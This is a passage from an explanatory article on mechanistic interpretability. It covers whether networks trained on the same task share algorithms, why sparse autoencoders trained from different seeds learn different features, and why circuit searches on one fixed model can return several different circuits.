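The answer to whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends on the description:

| What the description includes | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Combining several periodic clues to find one answer | Yes, in the Clock and Pizza models examined |
| The geometry of the first-layer inputs | Yes for both attention types, but not for the network with side-by-side embeddings |
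| How strongly the output scores depend on $a-b$ | No, in the two models that Zhong's team compared |
| Which values of $w$ the network uses, and how many | No, not even between seeds |

The first row may be enough to explain how networks can do modular addition, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the last two rows. This is because a single Pizza circle fails on opposite pairs, while a single Clock circle does not.

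### When two models share an interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to define such agreement precisely. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal model that matches a network's computation, and its implementations as all the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if each implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other.

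Whether two networks count as equivalent under this definition depends on how much detail the interpretation includes. Sun and Toneva discuss both extremes. Every successful network implements an interpretation that specifies only the mapping from inputs to correct outputs, while an interpretation that specifies the entire network has only one implementation. The Clock and the Pizza can therefore be equivalent under an interpretation that includes only periodic clues, but different under one that specifies how the network combines the two numbers.

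Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a model's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where closeness means how well a linear map converts one set into the other. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer about half the time. Over $n$ rounds, with one comparison from each model's side per round, the score is

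$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

where $s$ counts the comparisons in which the model's own variant was closer. With 100 rounds and 200 comparisons, a count of 100 gives a congruity of 1, a count of 150 gives 0.5, and a count of 200 gives 0.

They tested this on transformers programmed by hand to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. For each program, they produced 100 models with different weights and architectures. Models with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how similar two methods were.

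The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but for trained models it does require a circuit, to determine which components are safe to change. If the circuit search missed a component, some variants may no longer work the same way. Variants made by editing one model also stay close to it and may cover only a small part of the possible implementations. Two models trained from different seeds could then get a low score even if they run the same algorithm, because each resembles its own edited copies more than it resembles the other.

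### Shared computations in language models

Schiffman also applied ACE to six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The first task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets is". The measure was the probability that a model favours plural verbs more for a plural subject than for a singular one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal.

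In every model, ACE found a single direction in a late layer that controlled the choice:

| Intervention | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the core | 0.92–1.00 |
| Remove the core | 0.10–0.24 |
| Reverse the core | 0.02–0.09 |

Removing the core pushed the scores well below chance, so the rest of the hidden state still contained information about grammatical number. The other noun in these prompts always differed in number from the subject, and the models were probably matching the verb to that noun instead.

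Positions along this direction correlated between model families at 0.62 to 0.94. This may be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, for the same reason as in the Markov chain. ACE isolates whatever controls one number, the preference for plural over singular verbs, so models with similar preferences will tend to have similar positions along the direction. In GPT-2 Large, the core came from the final hidden state, where a single linear readout can only give a one-dimensional core. The experiment locates the result of the computation in each model but doesn't show how the models decide which noun is the subject.

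Completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" is a more informative task because it has an intermediate step. Schiffman extracted one core at the second "John" and another at the final token. Together they had between 16 and 143 dimensions, at most 4.8% of the hidden state's width. On new sentences and names, keeping only these cores preserved the models' choices almost perfectly, and reversing either one switched the answer. Removing both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69. Some models still scored above chance, so those models had another way to find the answer.

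Schiffman then fitted an operator that predicts the final core from the earlier one. Replacing the earlier core with one from a sentence that repeated the other name changed the final core, and each model's own operator explained 77% of that change on average. An operator from another model explained 60% when linear maps were used to align the cores, and about 0% when the alignment was shuffled. A model could answer correctly without passing information between these two positions in this way, so this is better evidence of a shared step than the agreement task provides. It doesn't show how each model detects the repeated name or which heads move the information.

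Sun and Toneva tested the same task on GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes and found that the two families differ. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier studies that found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Congruity is also a stricter test than operator transfer. Two models score high only if they are about as similar to each other as to their own variants, whereas a transferred operator can explain 60% of a change and still miss real differences.

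Neither study compared different seeds of the same model on this task. The six models in the ACE experiment differ in size, training data and often architecture, so a step they share would probably also be shared by models that differ only in seed. The difference between GPT-2 and Pythia is harder to apply to seeds, because any of the other differences between the two families could have caused it.

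## Why do sparse autoencoders with different seeds find different features?

Two SAEs can learn very different dictionaries even when they are trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and differ only in their starting weights.

An SAE works in two steps. For a hidden state $h$, it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

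where $z$ lists the activation of every latent and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Each latent therefore has two directions. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which hidden states activate it, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, normally of length 1, is what it adds to the reconstruction.

In the standard version, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. Either way, the loss has many local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers it, and the starting weights influence which minimum training reaches.

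### Pairing up the latents

Latents, like heads, have arbitrary numbers, so researchers have to match them first, although two SAEs on the same model need no rotation. Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B's latent 1 | B's latent 2 | B's latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A's latent 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| A's latent 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

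The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs each latent in A with the same-numbered latent in B, for a total of 1.80 and an average of 0.60. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, only the first pair passes, so the SAEs share one latent in three. A looser rule matches each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B, even if that neighbour is already matched. A's latent 2 then matches B's latent 1 at 0.90, and the share rises to two in three.

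The cutoff of 0.7 is common but somewhat arbitrary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used it to compare SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2, but used 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2, when they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. More similar latents tended to make the reconstructions worse, because they duplicated information already there.

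A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best matches among random directions would usually be below 0.2 here too. But it is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, because directions with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

### Fewer than half in common

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

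They then trained seven more SAEs from new seeds. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these would probably recur with more seeds, since a latent that appears in 10% of runs has a 43% chance of being absent from all eight. But the share without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results much better than one that falls to zero. In a larger test, SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents.

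Many of the latents without counterparts were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well a model could use the description to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The algorithm matched it with a latent that responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation latent.

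Earlier, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had found in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar latents from two seeds on GPT-2 small. They also trained SAEs end to end, which requires an SAE to preserve the model's final predictions but not to reconstruct the hidden state. Those SAEs learned quite different latents from each seed. When they also required the SAEs to match the model's hidden states in later layers, the latents became similar again. Many dictionaries can preserve the same predictions, so when training requires nothing else, the seed has more influence on which dictionary the SAE learns.

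### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

A comparison of two SAEs can show only whether a latent recurred once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. This let them estimate how likely each latent is to reappear in a new run. For latent $i$ in a chosen SAE, the estimate is

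$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

where $N=95$ is the number of other SAEs, $e_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ in SAE $k$. The bracket counts 1 if SAE $k$ contains a match and 0 if it doesn't. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 SAEs has an estimated reappearance probability of 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.04.

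The average estimate over all latents was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95, which here means a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and unstable if its estimate is at most 0.05, which means no more than four matches. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Another of their comparisons, apparently for the same configuration, gives 45% and 8%, so small differences between such figures may not mean much.

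### Why one study reports 42% and the other 75%

The average reappearance probability is also the share of latents that one SAE can expect to find in another. The 75% on GPT-2 and the 42% on Pythia are therefore the same kind of number, but almost everything else about the two experiments differs:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Hidden states | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream after layer 7 |
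| Latents per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| What counts as a match | Same one-to-one partner for encoder and decoder, with both cosines at least 0.7 | Any latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 |
| Average share matched | 42% | 75% |

The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching explains very little. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, and the two sets of matched latents had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose found almost no difference too. They also required the encoder directions to match, which can only lower the share of matched latents, though neither study measured by how much.

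The model and dictionary size can't explain the whole gap either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of a version of Pythia-160M. At layer 7, 57% of the latents were stable. Even if none of the others had ever recurred, the average share matched would have been at least 54%, well above 42%. The rest of the gap must come from the encoder requirement, where in the model the SAEs were attached, or other training settings.

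Larger dictionaries don't consistently make features more or less reproducible across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents. In the other study, quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia. The unstable share also varied with depth, falling from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10 with 16,384 latents. A reproducibility figure is therefore hard to interpret without the model, layer, dictionary size and matching rule.

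Some papers report the average cosine similarity between matched latents instead of the share of latents that match, which can make SAEs seem more consistent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that high consistency is attainable and reports an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. The average would also be 0.80 if 70% of the latents matched at 0.98 and the other 30%, at 0.38, had no real counterpart.

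### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents in the GPT-2 experiment were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling. A typical description of an unstable latent was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar ways of stating a purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

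Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much stable and unstable latents contribute by setting the activations of randomly chosen latents to zero. They masked stable latents in one condition and four times as many unstable latents in the other, because unstable latents are active less often. They then measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the hidden states, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstructions were inserted into it.

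Masking unstable latents did little harm on either measure, even though masking far fewer stable latents did much more harm, so stable latents carry most of what the SAE captures. However, both measures are averages over all tokens, so a latent for a rare word fragment could be essential whenever that fragment appears and still barely affect the average. The experiment can't rule this out, and it could matter to someone studying a rare behaviour.

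### Different latents for the same plane

An unstable latent might be an accident of one run. It might also be one of several equally good ways to describe something that every run captures. Suppose part of the hidden state varies within a plane, with no direction more common than any other. SAE A covers the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and SAE B uses three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two active latents:

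| Point to reconstruct | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 at 0 degrees | One latent, at 0 degrees | Two latents, at 60 and 300 degrees |
| Length 1 at 60 degrees | Two latents, at 0 and 120 degrees | One latent, at 60 degrees |

Each SAE has a lower loss on some points, but their losses over the whole plane are equal, so the loss doesn't favor either. The closest latents in A and B are 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.5, so at a cutoff of 0.7 the SAEs share no latents even though they describe the same plane.

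Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this kind of ambiguity could produce unstable latents. They created 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each artificial hidden state was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK SAEs trained on this data from different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. However, the subspaces they covered were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

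A theorem that Song and colleagues adapt from earlier mathematics helps explain the result. Suppose every hidden state is a sum of at most $k$ features, no two different combinations of $k$ features produce the same sum, and the data include enough different combinations. Then all SAEs that reconstruct the hidden states perfectly have the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary when three or more features lie in a plane, because an SAE can usually replace a combination of two of them with a different combination that has the same sum.

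The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how many dimensions each kind of latent effectively uses, comparing sets of equal size. The unstable latents used 59% to 65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, and the stable ones used about 80%. The leading directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also closely captured those in another. But two random 480-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream would capture about 62% of each other, so some of the overlap between seeds comes from the size of the subspaces.

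Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the decoder directions of one SAE to separate unstable latents from the rest. It worked almost equally well on SAEs from other seeds, so unstable latents tend to lie in the same recognisable region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues say that ambiguity within a shared subspace explains how instability can arise, but that they haven't shown it is the cause for every unstable latent.

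### How the type of SAE changes the result

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several such limits. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

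| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
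| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The SAEs with an L1 penalty were by far the most stable, which fits the early results on GPT-2 small, but they also reconstructed the hidden states less well. Within the TopK family, every increase in $k$ improved reconstruction and lowered stability. However, SAEs that reconstruct equally well can differ in stability. JumpReLU with 93 active latents per token explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents, though the extra active latents make each reconstruction harder to read.

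Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking on artificial data, where TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Every input in that experiment combined exactly three features, and the TopK SAEs used $k = 3$. The number of features in real hidden states probably varies from token to token, so a fixed $k$ would sometimes be too high or too low.

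Stopping training too early accounts for some of the disagreement between seeds, but it can't account for all of it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main type of SAE on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

### What should count as a feature?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, two SAEs can find different features without either being wrong, just as two maps can divide the same country into different regions.

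Leask and colleagues support this view with evidence that doesn't depend on seeds. They ask whether latents are canonical, meaning they form a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They found that smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstructions were also noticeably worse on text where that latent was active.

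Larger SAEs are more complete, but their latents can often be split into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs trained directly on the model. The decomposition was approximate, explaining 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

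The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn latents for combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and needs only one at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue".

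This example also suggests that a stable latent isn't necessarily one of the model's real features. Every seed has the same sparsity penalty, so "blue square" could appear in every run. The share of latents that are stable also depends on the type of SAE. On the same layer of GPT-2, 81% were stable in one type and 50% in another, even though the model's features were the same. Stability still provides some evidence about the model, since SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents. A stable latent shows that the hidden states and the SAE's objective together favour a particular direction. To find out whether the model uses that direction, researchers have to intervene on it.

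A third option is to treat the subspace as the basic unit, which works well when a property doesn't divide naturally into separate directions. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work that found a group of SAE latents in GPT-2 whose combined activity arranges the days of the week in a circle. The plane containing that circle has a clear meaning, though it makes little sense to single out one direction in it as the true feature.

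Subspaces small enough to interpret are hard to find. A plane for weekdays is useful, but a 450-dimensional region that contains most of the unstable latents in GPT-2 explains almost nothing by itself. Until someone can divide that region into meaningful parts, the pragmatic view fits the evidence best. A researcher can use a latent if it helps to predict or change the model's behaviour, and can check whether it appears with a few other seeds before claiming that it is more than just one convenient description among others.

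### Making SAEs agree

The simplest remedy is to choose a more stable type of SAE, but this often makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss by pooling the latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, the resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two standard tests of SAE quality and slightly worse on two others.

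Pooling requires training several SAEs to produce one, although a modest number was enough. Tuning made some of the selected latents less reproducible. This suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction, and that an SAE will drift back towards them if training continues.

Another approach limits which directions an SAE can learn. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues require each decoder direction to be close to a weighted average of real hidden states:

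$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

The rows of $D$ are the decoder directions, and the rows of $C$ are 32,000 representative points from the data. The weights in each row of $W$ are never negative and add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation. On DINOv2, an image model, the average cosine between matched latents from different seeds was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. The variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

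Some of this agreement could come from initialization. The published code initializes each latent at one of the representative points, so runs that share those points would begin with the same dictionary. The method may also suit images better than text. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions with it on a language model's hidden states.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train SAEs whose latents have a fixed order of importance. The SAE has to reconstruct the hidden state from its first latent alone, from its first two, and so on:

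$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell}p(\ell)\,\big\lVert X-D\Lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{Top}_m(Z)\big\rVert_F^2$$

Here the columns of $X$ are hidden states, the columns of $D$ are decoder directions, $\mathrm{Top}_m(Z)$ contains the $m$ largest activations for each hidden state, $\Lambda_\ell$ keeps only the first $\ell$ latents, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight on cutoff $\ell$. The hope is that early latents, which have to be useful on their own, will converge to the same directions in every run. A consistent order isn't valuable in itself, since the Hungarian algorithm can match latents in any order.

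This worked only for the early latents. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents per SAE, the early latents of the ordered SAEs were more consistent across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, a related design that orders latents in a few large groups. The later latents and the dictionary as a whole were less consistent. The ordered SAEs also had slightly worse reconstructions and took more computing power to train.

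Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of ordered SAEs on two different text datasets. When both SAEs in a pair had the same seed, and so the same starting weights, the average cosine between matched latents reached 0.8 and their order agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because the later latents had barely moved from their starting weights, so they matched without having learned the same thing.

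### Do decompositions of weights agree more?

SAEs divide hidden states into parts, but researchers can also divide the weights. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces $U_cV_c^\top$, where each piece responds to the direction $V_c$ in its input and writes the direction $U_c$ to its output. Training optimizes the pieces so that they add up to the original matrix and each input needs as few of them as possible. Removing the pieces that an input doesn't need must also leave the model's output unchanged.

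Full decompositions of a small four-layer language model weren't especially consistent between seeds, even though this extra constraint from the weights might be expected to narrow the possible answers. Between two seeds, the average best-match cosine was 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions, according to earlier work cited in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026).

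Vigouroux and Sharkey tried a narrower version on the same model. Their method decomposes only the parts of the weights needed for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder. They used the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Decompositions from two seeds agreed strongly, especially on the input directions. The output directions were less consistent in the attention heads' query and key matrices.

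They also decomposed each prompt separately. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt decompositions. Eighteen matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one, and 32 matched both. This is encouraging, because arbitrarily chosen pieces would be unlikely to separate so neatly into those that match one prompt and those that match both.

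The result covers two seeds and two short prompts in one small model, and Vigouroux and Sharkey didn't train SAEs on the same prompts for comparison. The ambiguity that affects SAEs can also occur in the weights. If a mechanism needs several pieces in one matrix, only their sum has to be right, so different seeds can split that sum differently. Query and key directions can also rotate together without changing where a head attends, which may explain why they agreed less between seeds.

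A narrow decomposition may also be consistent across seeds because it leaves out detail. The same two prompts activate 77 pieces in the targeted decomposition of this model and 1,708 in the full one. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute this difference to merging, in which the method can combine two pieces into one if they are always active together on the chosen prompts. Adding prompts that activate the pieces separately would separate them but also make the decomposition larger, and nobody knows yet whether the results would still be consistent across seeds.

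## Why can one fixed model yield several different circuits?

A circuit search can return different results on the same model because more than one circuit may satisfy the criteria for a good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria.

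Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They listed all its possible circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per perfect circuit.

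They also worked in the other direction, by choosing an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. They tried two:

- **OR–NAND:** check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that the inputs aren't both 1 (NAND).
- **Only-A-or-only-B:** check whether B is 1 and A isn't, check whether A is 1 and B isn't, and answer 1 if either is true.

Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to place them in its neurons.

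The test for a fit was a stricter form of activation patching, in which the network's output must match what the algorithm predicts for the same swap. The share of swaps where they match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score means the algorithm correctly predicts the output for every pair of inputs.

### One network, two valid explanations

A small network built by hand shows how both algorithms can pass. Its first layer has an OR neuron, a NAND neuron and a copy of B. The second layer combines these into an "only B" neuron and an "only A" neuron, and leaves its third neuron unused. The output is 1 if either "only" neuron is active.

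| A, B | OR | NAND | Copy of B | Only B | Only A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This network outputs 0 on (1, 1). Suppose we run it on that input but set the NAND neuron to 1, its value on (0, 1). The OR–NAND algorithm predicts an output of 1, because both of its conditions now hold. The network does output 1, because all three first-layer neurons are now 1, which activates "only B".

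Suppose we start again from (1, 1) and give the "only B" neuron its value from (0, 1). The only-A-or-only-B algorithm also correctly predicts 1. The predictions for every other swap are correct too, so both algorithms get a perfect score.

Here the two explanations are compatible because each describes a different layer. Someone who tested only one of them would have a correct but incomplete account. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they propose different steps or place the same steps in different neurons, so their totals can include pairs of explanations that are both true.

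The totals also include near-duplicates. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas fitted. One was "A or B, and not both". Another was "not (both or neither)", which is the same rule, located in the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two added redundant steps to this rule. The counts show that more than one explanation can meet the criteria, but they overstate how many different mechanisms are plausible.

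The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak correlation between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons.

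### How an automated search chooses edges

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 possible edges between its components, so researchers instead use algorithms that look for one good circuit.

A common choice is ACDC, short for automated circuit discovery. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe how it works:

1. Prepare pairs of prompts. Each pair has a clean prompt and a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the task.
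2. Start with every edge in the circuit, and work backwards from the output.
3. Replace the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, while keeping the edges already removed corrupted as well.
4. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the full model. Remove the edge for good if the change is below a threshold, and restore it otherwise.
5. Repeat until every edge has had a test.

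If $C$ is the current circuit, ACDC removes edge $e$ when

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}}\,\Vert\,p_{C\setminus e})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}}\,\Vert\,p_{C})<\tau$$

where KL divergence measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

Chance enters through the choice of prompts, and redundancy in the model can magnify its effect. Suppose edges X and Y carry the same signal, so the model needs only one of them, and the threshold is 0.001. ACDC tests X first:

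| | Change from removing X | Change from then testing Y | Edge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample of prompts | 0.0008, so remove X | 0.3, so keep Y | Y |
| Second sample of prompts | 0.0012, so keep X | 0.0007, so remove Y | X |

A difference of 0.0004 between samples has produced circuits with different edges. Testing Y before X could have the same effect.

ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in an edge's signal between the two prompts by the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that signal. A refinement called EAP-IG, for "integrated gradients", averages the gradient over $m$ points between the clean input $x$ and the corrupted input $x'$:

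$$\text{score}(e)=(a'_e-a_e)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}g_e\Big(x+\tfrac{i}{m}(x'-x)\Big)$$

Here $a_e$ and $a'_e$ are the edge's signals on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $g_e$ is the gradient.

The averaging helps when the output has stopped responding to a signal. Suppose performance rises one-for-one with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. The signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting it lowers performance by 1. The gradient at the clean prompt is 0, so plain EAP gives the edge a score of 0. The gradient averages 1/3 over the whole path from 3 to 0, so EAP-IG gives the correct score, −3 × 1/3 = −1.

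Both methods average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. An edge near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much this matters in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, so it should come with a margin of error, like an opinion poll's average.

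They first measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation added further noise.

Next, they repeated whole circuit searches with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were name completion, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a year later than the one in the prompt. In the bootstrap condition, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also tested newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

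| What changed | Average Jaccard overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Freshly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. Leaving out a task on which circuits do badly would lower the average error.

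The high error also affects what the low overlap means. In a separate comparison of search settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges, and on the name task they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour, the differences between them show that the search is unreliable, not that the behaviour has rival explanations. In the XOR network, by contrast, all 85 circuits were perfect.

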